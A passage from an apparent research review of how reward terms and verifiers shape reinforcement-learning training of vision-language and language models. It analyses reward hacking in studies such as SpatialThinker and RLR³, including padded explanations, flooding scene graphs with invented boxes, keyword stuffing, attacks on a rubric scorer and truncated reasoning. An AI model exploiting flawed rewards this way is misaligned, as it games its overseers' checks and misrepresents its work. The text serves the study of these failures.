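| None (starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact true score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features suffice to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
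| Share of the relevant features cited | 0.692 |
| True score with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| True score with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked whether the cited features sufficed didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the test cases while the true score fell to 0.667, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. The verifier that scored the share of relevant features had the same weakness and led to the same padding.

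The decision-only reward did less damage in these runs, although it checked less. Almost every response contained the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from. But the ordering isn't dependable, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, one decision-only run lost as much true score as the run that rewarded sufficiency.

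To compare the two directions of error, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula:

loss of true score ≈ *b* × *s* × *u*

Here *s* is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and *u* is the share of training steps on which the rewards differ. The coefficient *b* was 1.81 for verifiers that over-credit on average and 0.77 for those that under-credit. If *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for verifiers that over-credit and 0.09 for those that under-credit.

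Over-crediting therefore did about 2.3 times as much harm as under-crediting for the same amount of misranking (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). In the repeat experiment, the ratio was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5). The finding that over-crediting does more harm looks fairly reliable, but the size of the difference doesn't. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiment and by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten later runs.

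Experiments with random errors are less consistent. Gupta and Joshi describe one on code generation that held the verifier's signal (1 minus the rates of false acceptance and false rejection) constant. At a signal of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for an accurate verifier. The loss was about 1.3 times as large when false acceptances predominated as when false rejections did. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a GSM8K experiment in which random false rejections did more damage. Since no model can learn to trigger a random error, false acceptances may be especially dangerous only when they follow a pattern.

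The grounding score in Argos ignores missing objects, which is the opposite gap from that of the verifiers that encouraged padding. By analogy, we would expect it to encourage shorter lists of objects, not longer ones. The analogy is limited because Argos gates its grounding reward and the access-policy task involved no images.

An extra verifier can be useful even if it is imperfect. The language model that identified the cited features ranked the worse of two explanations higher 9% of the time, and training with it worked as well as training with the exact score. On average, it gave explanations slightly too little credit. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a verifier's ranking errors before training and, when a choice is unavoidable, preferring one that gives too little credit.

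### Mistakes that repeat across questions

A verifier's error rate also doesn't show whether it makes the same mistake on many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied these repeated mistakes with a tiny language model that multiplied single digits. On each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer without changing the verifier's error rate.

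Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share was 2.5% when a different wrong answer was rewarded for each of the 64 questions, and 16.0% when the same one was rewarded for all of them. True accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0% respectively. The 16.0% figure has a standard error of five points, so it isn't clearly above the starting level. Under GRPO with groups of eight, however, the share rose by 66 points with the same wrong answer and fell by 10 points with different ones.

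This happens because all the questions update the same parameters. If a wrong answer is rejected on most questions, training on them makes it less likely everywhere, including on the few where it is accepted. If it is accepted on all of them, training does nothing to make it less likely. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions on which the wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered.

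They also compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of verifier errors. True accuracy was 98.7% after removing the wrong answer that all the questions shared, and 90.9% after removing the scattered errors. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

For a VLM, the detector's mistaking one lamp for a cup is like a scattered error. A grounding score that rises whenever the response points at the largest object is more like a shared error, because the same trick works on many photographs. An extra verifier that rejects the trick on some photographs could help even on those where it misses the trick. In a second version of the experiment, training suppressed a shared wrong answer even when the verifier accepted it on half the questions. But the model had only about 102,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the errors, so the thresholds they found may not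 carry over to VLMs.

A mistake that every verifier makes also cannot be detected from the training records. Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. If the verifier gives the same rewards whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, the records are the same in both cases, and no monitoring program can tell them apart. Recording each verifier's score separately would reveal disagreements, but not the errors that all of them miss.

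They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made hacking easy because the model had already learned from examples that copied the hint.

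Checking accepted responses against the true answers reversed the result. The researchers used these checks to adjust each update to make the known errors less likely. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

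## When do added reward terms create new ways to cheat?

The easiest way for a model to earn an added reward may have little to do with the task. Two studies of VLMs found signs of this in training. In one, a reward for accurate boxes around objects cut answer accuracy from 75% to 24%, because the model earned more by listing far too many boxes. In the other, a crude check for visual evidence made bad responses slightly more common at all four model sizes. Each study also found a version of its added terms that did no visible harm, but the evidence that these versions helped is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

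### The SpatialThinker reward

*SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on about 7,000 multiple-choice questions about the layout of photographs, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Before it reasons and answers, the model must write a scene graph that lists objects, each with a label and a box, and the relations between them, such as "cup, on, table". The photographs came from Visual Genome, where people had already drawn the boxes and recorded the relations, so a program could compare the model's scene graph with a human one. The reward therefore needed no object detector or judge whose mistakes the model might exploit.

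The finished reward is:

*R* = 0, if the format is invalid

*R* = 0.1 + 0.5*a* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*a* × *s*, if the format is valid

The format is valid if every section is present and a program can read the scene graph. The answer score *a* is 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. Because *a* also multiplies the last term, the model gets no reward for its boxes unless the answer is correct, much as in Argos.

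The count score *c* compares the length of the lists with the human scene graph:

*c* = 0.7 × max(0, 1 − |objects listed − true objects| / true objects) + 0.3 × (the same for relations)

To compute the box score *s*, a program pairs each listed object with at most one true object, and vice versa, choosing the pairs so that labels and positions match as well as possible. It then averages the pairs' overlap scores. Each overlap score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, minus penalties for the distance between their centres and for any difference in shape, so a box that misses its object entirely still scores higher the closer it is.

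Suppose a photograph has four relevant objects and three relations. A response lists five objects and three relations, its boxes score 0.6, and its answer is right. Its count score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825, so its reward is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.165 + 0.12 = 0.885. With a wrong answer, the same scene graph would earn 0.265.

### How the box term caused a collapse

Batra and colleagues arrived at this reward in steps, measuring accuracy on questions that they had kept out of training.

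| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Format and answer | 74.9 |
| Plus box score | 23.7 |
| Plus count score | 61.7 |
| Plus gate, and only question-relevant objects | 76.3 |
| Same reward, filtered data | 87.9 |

Adding the box score lowered accuracy by 51 points, to 23.7%. That is about what blind guessing would achieve, since the questions have four options and the right answers are spread evenly among them. The untrained models score 74.3% (3B) and 77.5% (7B) on the final version of this test.

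A model can exploit the way the program pairs predicted boxes with true ones. Suppose a photograph contains one cup, and a single box around it would score 0.5. If the response instead lists thirty cups in slightly different places, the program keeps the best match, which might score 0.8, and ignores the other 29. Batra and colleagues observed this behaviour in training, where models filled their scene graphs with invented objects. Random boxes occasionally matched a true one well, which inflated the box score while the answers got worse.

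The average also doesn't count true objects that a response leaves out, so the model could have cheated by listing a single easy object. In training, it happened to learn to output a very large number of boxes instead.

It is less clear why the answers got so much worse. Batra and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens in their benchmark tests, and the answer comes last, so a long enough list of boxes would leave no room for it. If this explains most of the collapse, the model may still have been able to locate objects. The paper doesn't report what share of responses lacked an answer.

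The collapse is harder to explain given the published weights, under which a correct answer is worth 0.5 and perfect boxes only 0.2. Even with no gate and no count score, a wrong response with perfect boxes would earn 0.3, while a correct one with a box score of zero would earn 0.6. A model that maximised its reward wouldn't give up correct answers for better boxes. The early experiments may have used other weights, but GRPO's normalisation is another possible explanation.

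Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. Four list one box each, with a box score of 0.5, and four list thirty boxes each, with a box score of 0.8. Their rewards are 0.70 and 0.76. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, just as if four responses had been wrong and four right. Long lists can therefore spread even while every answer stays correct. If longer lists later make all the responses in a group wrong, the box score again decides which ones training reinforces. This is an inference from the formula, because the published training curves cover only the finished version of the reward.

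*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a general tendency for the highest-variance reward to have the most influence on the advantage when GRPO adds several rewards together. It rescales each reward by its variance, which avoided hacking in machine translation and instruction following. But rescaling wouldn't fix a loophole like the one for surplus boxes, and it could give the box score as much influence as the answer.

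### What the count score repaired

Because of the count score, most surplus boxes lower the total reward. With *N* true objects, each extra box subtracts 0.2 × 0.7/*N* = 0.14/*N* through the count score. It normally improves the match for one object, and raising that object's overlap score by *Δ* adds 0.2*Δ*/*N*. An extra box therefore raises the total reward only if *Δ* exceeds 0.7, whatever the number of objects, which requires the first box to have been badly off.

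The penalty stops growing once a response lists twice the true number of objects, because the object part of the count score is then zero. But the penalty has already reached 0.14 by that point, and the extra boxes would have to raise the average overlap by more than 0.7 to offset it.

Shen and colleagues penalized the same problem more heavily in their detection experiment by multiplying the reward by the ratio of true to predicted boxes. If an image has four objects, predicting forty boxes removes 90% of the accuracy reward, and predicting eighty removes 95%. SpatialThinker's count score can never lower the reward by more than 0.2.

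In that experiment, the boxes were the answer, so the excess boxes arose under an outcome-only reward. In SpatialThinker, they arose from an added reward term. Both cases happened because the scoring rule didn't penalize excess boxes, a flaw that either an outcome-only or a dense reward can have.

Shen and colleagues also tested their models on OVDEval, a detection benchmark that includes misleading descriptions. The starting model scored 25.5. Training with the flawed reward lowered this to 21.7, and the penalty for surplus boxes raised it to 31.0. Most of the recovery came from named people, logos and landmarks. The penalty raised the score for celebrities from 10.5 to 55.0. It did not undo all the damage from training, since the score for positions rose only from 39.6 to 42.9, still below the starting model's 47.9.

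A penalty for moving away from the starting model may also slow such growth in output. Shen and colleagues saw output length grow most in runs without this penalty. With SpatialThinker's final reward, removing the penalty lowered the 3B model's average on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations, counting and depth, from 73.7% to 71.9%. That difference is small, and the reward already limited the number of boxes.

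### Counting the right objects

With the count score, accuracy recovered to only 61.7%, still 13 points below accuracy with the simple reward. The human scene graphs covered the whole photograph, including background objects irrelevant to the question, so a response had to list everything in the photograph to earn a full score. Batra and colleagues found that the models produced exhaustive descriptions and generalised poorly.

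Batra and colleagues next restricted the human scene graph to objects relevant to the question and, at the same time, added the gate. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points, but we can't tell how much each change contributed because they were introduced together.

The published weights give some reason to credit the restriction more than the gate. Without the gate, a wrong response could earn at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 a correct response earns before any credit for counts or boxes. So in a group with both right and wrong answers, the gate wouldn't normally change which responses rank higher, although it widens the gap between right and wrong ones. If every answer is right, the gate has no effect. It changes the ranking mainly when every answer is wrong, by removing credit for well-placed boxes.

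The restriction has a weakness. A program decides which objects are relevant by searching the question for their labels, so a model can get most labels right by copying nouns from the question without looking at the photograph. It still has to look at the photograph to place the boxes.

In a later analysis, the trained 7B model's lists matched human lists much more closely for object labels than for relations. For each of 692 test questions, Batra and colleagues divided the number of items the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. The average was 0.957 for object labels and 0.319 for relations. The reward checks the number and format of relations, but not whether they are true.

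| Relations in the scene graph | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human list of at least half | 221 | 11 | 95.3 |
| Lower agreement | 365 | 95 | 79.3 |

Of the 586 correct answers, 365 (62%) came with a scene graph whose relations agreed poorly with the human list. These answers resemble the correct answers with contradictory reasoning that an outcome-only reward does not penalize. The comparison with the human list probably overstates the problem because it seems to require identical wording, so "near" and "next to" would count as different relations. The model may also have been poor at relations before training. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a rewarded scene graph as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

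The 16-point difference in accuracy doesn't prove that a good scene graph causes a good answer, because an easy photograph would make both more likely. Batra and colleagues conclude that the model can often answer correctly without an accurate scene graph.

### How much did the finished reward gain?

Before the data filtering, the finished reward beat the simple one by only 1.4 points (76.3% against 74.9%). Even with 1,000 test questions, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two independent models would be about ±3.8 points, so the extra terms had, at best, returned the model to where it would have been without them.

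The last step, to 87.9%, came from filtering the data, with the reward unchanged. Batra and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the recorded answers and discarded about a quarter of the questions as wrong or ambiguous. They removed such questions from the test as well as the training data, so scores would have risen even if training had produced an identical model.

Models trained with a simple reward scored 86.7% (3B) and 87.1% (7B) when the filtered data was used for both training and testing, about 12 points above the simple reward's score in the table. The filtering alone could explain the whole final step.

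The full reward had a clearer lead on the filtered data, where the 3B model scored 92.5% and the 7B scored 92.8%. Both leads were nearly six points, which exceeds the margin of error of about ±3 points for 692 questions. However, the models trained with the simple reward also wrote ordinary reasoning instead of scene graphs, and their reward weighted format and answer equally. The improvement might come from listing the objects before answering rather than from scoring the list. A fair test would require both models to produce the same kind of scene graph and reward its contents in only one.

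The in-domain scores are also inconsistent. On the same 692 questions, the paper reports both 92.8% and 84.7% for the 7B model, and both 92.5% and 76.0% for the 3B model. It doesn't explain these gaps, which are larger than the improvement in question.

By contrast, the balance between objects and relations within the count score hardly matters. Batra and colleagues tried four weightings, and the best and worst differed by only eight questions out of 692.

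### Transfer to real-world images

The added terms look better on other benchmarks. Batra and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks of real-world and general visual questions, which they treat as out-of-domain. The table gives the average change from the starting model in percentage points, calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.6 | +2.8 |
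| Simple reward (format and answer) | +4.9 | +1.9 |
| Full SpatialThinker reward | +7.6 | +5.3 |

The paper's summary lists slightly different gains for the simple reward (+6.0 and +2.7) and the full one (+8.5 and +5.2). In both sets of figures, the full reward leads by 2.5 to 3.5 points at each size. It scored higher in 11 of the 12 individual comparisons.

At 7B, about two thirds of the full reward's lead over the simple one came from two benchmarks. On VStarBench, whose questions are about particular objects in complex scenes, the model trained with the full reward scored 81.7%. The model trained with the simple reward scored 73.9%, below the starting model's 75.9%. On HallusionBench, the two trained models scored 66.4% and 60.7%, respectively. Practice in locating objects ought to help on both benchmarks.

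The 7B models showed a similar pattern on a set of Lego puzzles that require several steps of spatial reasoning. The simple reward lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 29.7%, while the full reward raised it to 37.7%. The 3B model also lost accuracy with the simple reward and gained with the full one. But on another test that combines several views of a scene, the two rewards led to scores within a point of each other at both model sizes.

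This consistency is the best evidence in SpatialThinker that training with the finished reward and its scene graph helps the model beyond the training questions. The evidence is limited, as in the in-domain comparison, because the output format changed along with the reward. It also doesn't show that the added terms reduced reward hacking. In the only experiment that introduced them in steps, the first added term caused the hacking and the later ones fixed it.

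### Scoring refusals, words and visual evidence

Yao and colleagues tested a different kind of added term. In their main task, the model saw images paired with requests, some harmless and some dangerous, and had to decide whether to help or refuse. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, starting each from an SFT checkpoint. The basic version of the task used 649 training prompts and 320 test prompts (239 harmless and 81 risky). Another version added ambiguous prompts.

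The reward labeled "outcome-only" never compares the response with a correct answer. A program searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "unable to" and assigns points based on whether the response refuses and whether the prompt is labeled harmless or risky. Small terms for length and repetition subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for any response longer than five words.

On a harmless prompt, any response that isn't a refusal earns 1.5 for behaviour. A six-word nonsense response would earn 1.54 in total, while a helpful 100-word answer would earn 0.60.

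Their answer-aware reward adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response written by a larger model:

word score = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words gets 1.5. Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusing. The table gives both sets of payoffs, with the second set halved, as in their formula.

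| Prompt | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +1 | −1.25 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

A third reward, which they call evidence-aware, keeps these terms and adds two checks against the image. Before training, a larger VLM wrote a list of about 19 visible things for each image. The response earns a bonus for mentioning items on the list and a penalty for words that appear neither there nor in the reference:

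evidence bonus = 0.75 × √(share of listed items mentioned)

unsupported-word penalty = 1.6 × (share of the response's content words in neither list)

Despite the name, this version only matches words and does not check the image during training. Yao and colleagues also built a version that replaces both terms with a judgement by Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger VLM. The judge receives the image and the response and decides whether the main claims are grounded (+1 point), partially grounded (+0.25) or not grounded (−1).

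### How Yao and colleagues measured hacking

For their oracle, they also used Qwen3-VL-235B. It had the image, the request, the risk label and the reference response, and it produced the following measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking, for example because they are generic or refuse a harmless request.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among prompts on which the trained model's response earns a higher training reward than the SFT checkpoint's response.
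- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10, between the SFT checkpoint and the trained model.
- The worse rate is the share of prompts on which that quality score fell.

Some of these measures capture less than their names suggest. The reward hacking rate includes bad responses that the SFT checkpoint would have given anyway, and it doesn't require the training reward to have risen. The reward-oracle gap is only a change in judged quality and doesn't include any reward.

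The newly rewarded failure rate comes closest to the usual definition of reward hacking, because it requires both a higher training reward and a bad response. Yao and colleagues report that it exceeded the overall hacking rate, and they conclude that training creates new failures. But the rate can include prompts on which the earlier response was also bad. Suppose 100 of 320 responses are bad, and the reward rose on 200 prompts, 80 of which have bad responses. The newly rewarded failure rate would be 40%, against an overall rate of 31%, even if the SFT checkpoint had failed on the same prompts. Showing that a failure is new requires judging both responses by the same standard.

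Under the answer-aware reward, average quality rose at every model size, but the worse rate, the share of prompts on which quality fell, was still 40.0% at 2B, 35.3% at 4B, 41.7% at 8B and 26.4% at 32B. Under the outcome-only reward, it was 54.9% even at 32B. Small random drops in the judge's scores would also count towards these figures.

### Word matching helped, and evidence matching didn't

The table gives the reward hacking rate on the test without ambiguous prompts.

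| Model size | Outcome-only (%) | Answer-aware (%) | Evidence-aware, by keywords (%) | Change from adding evidence terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | +2.2 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | +3.4 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | +2.7 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | +2.2 |

The answer-aware reward produced less hacking at every model size. The reduction was about 17 points for the two smaller models, well beyond the 95% margin of about ±7. For the larger models, it was 4.6 and 6.4 points, close to the margin of about ±6.

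The refusal payoffs changed at the same time, so the improvement might not come from word matching. On prompts with clear labels, though, the balance between refusing and answering barely moved. Leaving out the terms for words and length, if a model thinks a prompt is risky with probability *p* and otherwise harmless, the outcome-only payoffs favour refusing when *p* exceeds 33%, and the new payoffs favour it when *p* exceeds 36%. The bigger change was that refusal payoffs became smaller relative to the new word score, so the word score probably explains much of the improvement.

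For ambiguous prompts, the original reward values gave 1.5 points more for refusing than for answering, while the new ones give 0.35 points more for answering. That reversal alone could explain any fall in needless refusals on these prompts. Even with the answer-aware reward, hacking was more common on the test with ambiguous prompts, at 30.6%, 19.9%, 19.5% and 15.8% from the smallest model to the largest.

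The last two rewards are the more relevant comparison for whether a grounding check reduces hacking, because both include some check on the answer. In this comparison, the added terms seem to have done slight harm. With 320 test prompts, the 2B model's 25.5% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the 2.2-point rise amounts to seven prompts. None of the four increases would be convincing alone.

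All four results are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight if either direction were equally likely. The models answered the same test prompts, so the four results aren't fully independent. Keyword matching seems unlikely to help, but the evidence that it hurts is only suggestive.

Yao and colleagues attribute the harm to responses that mention objects without using them. Under the formula, such mentions can raise the score in two ways. Suppose a response has 20 content words, ten of which appear in neither list, and mentions five of 20 visible items. It receives a bonus of 0.375 and a penalty of 0.8. If it then names the other 15 items, one word each, the bonus rises to 0.75. The penalty falls to 0.457, because the ten unsupported words are now a smaller share of 35. After subtracting 0.15 for length, the score is 0.57 higher, even though the added list may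 have nothing to do with the request.

A penalty meant to discourage invented content therefore makes padding more attractive. It also lowers the reward for harmless differences in wording, such as "vehicle" where both lists say "car". Some of the increase in hacking might come from this pressure against useful words rather than from padding. Separating the two effects would take one training run with only the bonus and another with only the penalty.

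The answer-aware reward leaves some room for keyword stuffing, although Yao and colleagues say it wasn't possible. The reward's word score rewards vocabulary and ignores whether the sentences make sense. Raising the share of reference words from 25% to 36% adds 0.3 points, enough to offset the penalty for 30 extra words. Matching the reference still improved responses overall, which suggests that a flawed check can help when it replaces a weaker one.

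### Does a better verifier reverse the result?

On chart questions, adding the large VLM's judgement to an answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the verifier is, not on how much information the reward contains.

The conclusion is plausible. Under the judge's instructions, a stock refusal isn't grounded just because it lists objects from the image, which is the kind of trick keyword matching would reward. But the comparison changes the verifier and also the task, from safety prompts to charts. A claim about a value on a chart is usually right or wrong, while the quality of a response to a dangerous request is harder to judge. Isolating the verifier's effect would require testing both verifiers on the same prompts.

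The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also served as judge in both training and evaluation, though with different instructions. Yao and colleagues write that their evaluation judge played no part in training, which is true of the keyword version but not of this one. A model trained to satisfy this judge may learn phrasing that the judge rates favorably, and the hacking rate would then fall without any real improvement. The 1.5-point difference is also small compared with the margin of error, which would be about ±4.5 points on a test of 320 questions.

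Human ratings of the same responses would help settle whether the judge is right. A judge from another model family would also help, because the trained models, the reference writer and the judge are all Qwen models.

The training method also affected the outcome. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted points for length, whatever the prompt. Of the three training methods, GRPO was consistently the most resistant to exploiting this reward. The reward was deliberately absurd, so the result doesn't show that GRPO would resist subtler loopholes. Batra and colleagues also used GRPO, and their models still flooded the scene graphs.

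### What gates and count limits can prevent

A gate that requires a correct answer does little to prevent padding when the model usually answers correctly. SpatialThinker's starting models were right about three quarters of the time, so even with a gate, most responses could have earned the box score from the beginning. A gate might have slowed the growth in extra boxes later, since a response with so many boxes that it failed to give the correct answer would have earned no credit for them.

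Yao and colleagues had no such gate on their evidence bonus, and adding one would be hard. An open-ended reply to a delicate request has no single correct answer for a program to match, so the gate would need its own reliable judge.

Count limits address padding more directly. Whether a score invites padding or omission depends largely on what it divides by.

| Score | Divides by | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
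| SpatialThinker's box score | Matched pairs | Surplus or missing boxes |
| Yao and colleagues' evidence bonus | Listed items in the image | Irrelevant additions |
| Argos's grounding score | Points named in the response | Missing objects |
| SpatialThinker's count score | True number of objects | Wrong objects in the right number |

Adding many random points would lower the Argos score, so SpatialThinker does not prove that Argos would fail in the same way. But it does show that a model can learn to exploit this kind of gap during training.

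One way to discourage both padding and omission is to add up the overlap of the matched pairs and divide by the number of listed objects or the number of true objects, whichever is larger. In the example with one cup, a response with thirty boxes, the best of which has an overlap of 0.8, would score 0.027 instead of 0.8. A response that listed only one of four cups, with a perfect box, would score 0.25 instead of 1.

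This still requires a reliable list of the relevant objects, which Visual Genome's annotations supply but most photographs lack. A count limit also doesn't check claims that the score leaves out, so SpatialThinker's model could produce the right number of relations and get most of them wrong.

Adding a check for every such claim may not solve the problem. Batra and colleagues report, without giving figures, that very detailed rewards often made their models worse. The responses settled into templates that scored well on the separate checks, and accuracy sometimes fell partway through training. Because of this, they kept the format and count checks fairly loose and rewarded well-placed boxes only when the answer was right.

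## What do other comparisons in vision-language models show?

Six other studies compare VLMs trained with richer rewards to VLMs trained with an outcome-only reward or something close to it. The models trained with richer rewards usually score higher on benchmarks, most often by one to three points on average. The evidence on reward hacking is weaker, because most of the studies infer hacking from accuracy or illustrate it with an example. In two of the studies, the added reward terms caused the hacking that the researchers describe.

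### A rubric for every question

Many visual questions have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore score each response against a rubric, a method they call RLR³. Before training, several leading AI models write a rubric of about three criteria for each question.

When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a number or the position of a box, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, the same language model compares the response with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model never receives the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. When it extracts a value, it doesn't receive the correct value, so it can't copy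 that instead.

Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. As with the gate in Argos, extra detail can't make up for a wrong answer.

Before adding the scores, RLR³ stretches each criterion's scores within the group. If three transcriptions of a text score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, all above a set threshold, their scores become 1, 0.78 and 0.5. This makes small differences count, but a response slightly behind the best in its group on two essential criteria of this kind then counts as only partly meeting both. Under the rule for essential criteria, it gets zero even if both transcriptions are nearly perfect.

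Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a VLM with about 30 billion parameters, on three public datasets. The table gives average accuracy on 15 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 73.5%.

| Training data | Outcome only (%) | RLR³ (%) | Benchmarks on which RLR³ was better, equal, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 10, 1, 4 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 12, 1, 2 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 9, 0, 6 |

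RLR³ was slightly ahead with all three datasets. Some of its largest gains were in counting, where accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.2% with the ViRL data. Its largest loss, with the DeepVision data, was on DynaMath, a test of visual mathematics, where it scored 76.4% against 80.0%.

Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which makes the scores in both columns somewhat too high. This probably didn't favour RLR³, because on many benchmarks the outcome-only runs improved early and then levelled off or declined, and choosing the best checkpoint hides the decline. Hacking might have caused the decline, but so could over-training or forgetting.

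### Testing the scorer with bad responses

The most useful part of the study for studying reward hacking is an audit of the scorer. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad responses and measured how often the scorer gave them undeserved credit. The set had 250 responses of each of four kinds: those that never stated a final answer, irrelevant ones, wrong but plausible ones, and deliberate attacks on the scorer. The researchers then repeated the audit with parts of the method removed.

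| Scorer | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | Undeserved credit: no final answer (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Plausible (%) | Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Unlimited exposure, including correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program to compare values | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

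Most of these differences are small for groups of 250 responses, but all 12 are in the same direction. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed and was highest for the version without the program, so a developer who tested only those responses would have had no reason to prefer the safer design.

The audit shows which errors a model could exploit, but not how often the trained model exploited them. It also leaves out the outcome-only check, which may be safer in one respect. A rule that checks only a marked final answer gives no credit to a response without one, whereas the RLR³ scorer gave such responses undeserved credit 11.5% of the time. Some of them contained the correct answer in their reasoning, so this error is milder than crediting a wrong answer.

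Even among ordinary responses, the scorer judged every criterion correctly for only 87.3%, so about one in eight had at least one scoring error.

### How scoring errors grow during training

The best measurements of how such errors affect training come from text-only models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in one set of runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in another. The oracle was a panel of three leading models from different developers.

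Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected, with each criterion weighted by its importance.

| Verifier and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
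| Weak, science | 19.8 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators because the first covers all criteria and the second covers only new credit. But training reinforces new credit, and the error rate there was far higher than the initial rate. The same caution applies to the audit of RLR³.

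The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weak verifier, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the score with the strong verifier was still rising at the end.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were nearly the same. Both gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or made a related but different claim. Adding a second language model as a verifier might therefore leave many of these mistakes in place.

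A stronger verifier also can't penalise faults that the rubric omits. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model after medical training with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

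None of these runs used images or an outcome-only reward, so they can't show which kind of reward a VLM exploits more. They show that a model can hack a reward made of many separate checks. RLR³ has some protection because a response must meet the essential criteria first. However, its scorer isn't given the image, so a response that invents an object no criterion covers isn't penalized for it.

### Scoring every reasoning step

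Step-by-step scores brought a different problem. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a process reward model that scores each step of a visual mathematics solution. The researchers first used these scores directly to train URSA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter VLM. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and another also gave each step its own reward. On 500 held-out questions from the same source as the training data, both versions were less accurate than the model trained only on the outcome reward. Their responses also became shorter, with fewer steps.

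The researchers trace the shortening to the process reward model's training data. In that data, steps after a first mistake rarely led to a correct answer, so the reward model learned to give later steps low scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for an average of 0.70. If the response stops after two steps, its average rises to 0.85, even though it may not have solved the problem.

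Their remedy, PS-GRPO, ignores the level of the scores and looks for a sudden fall between two consecutive steps of the same response:

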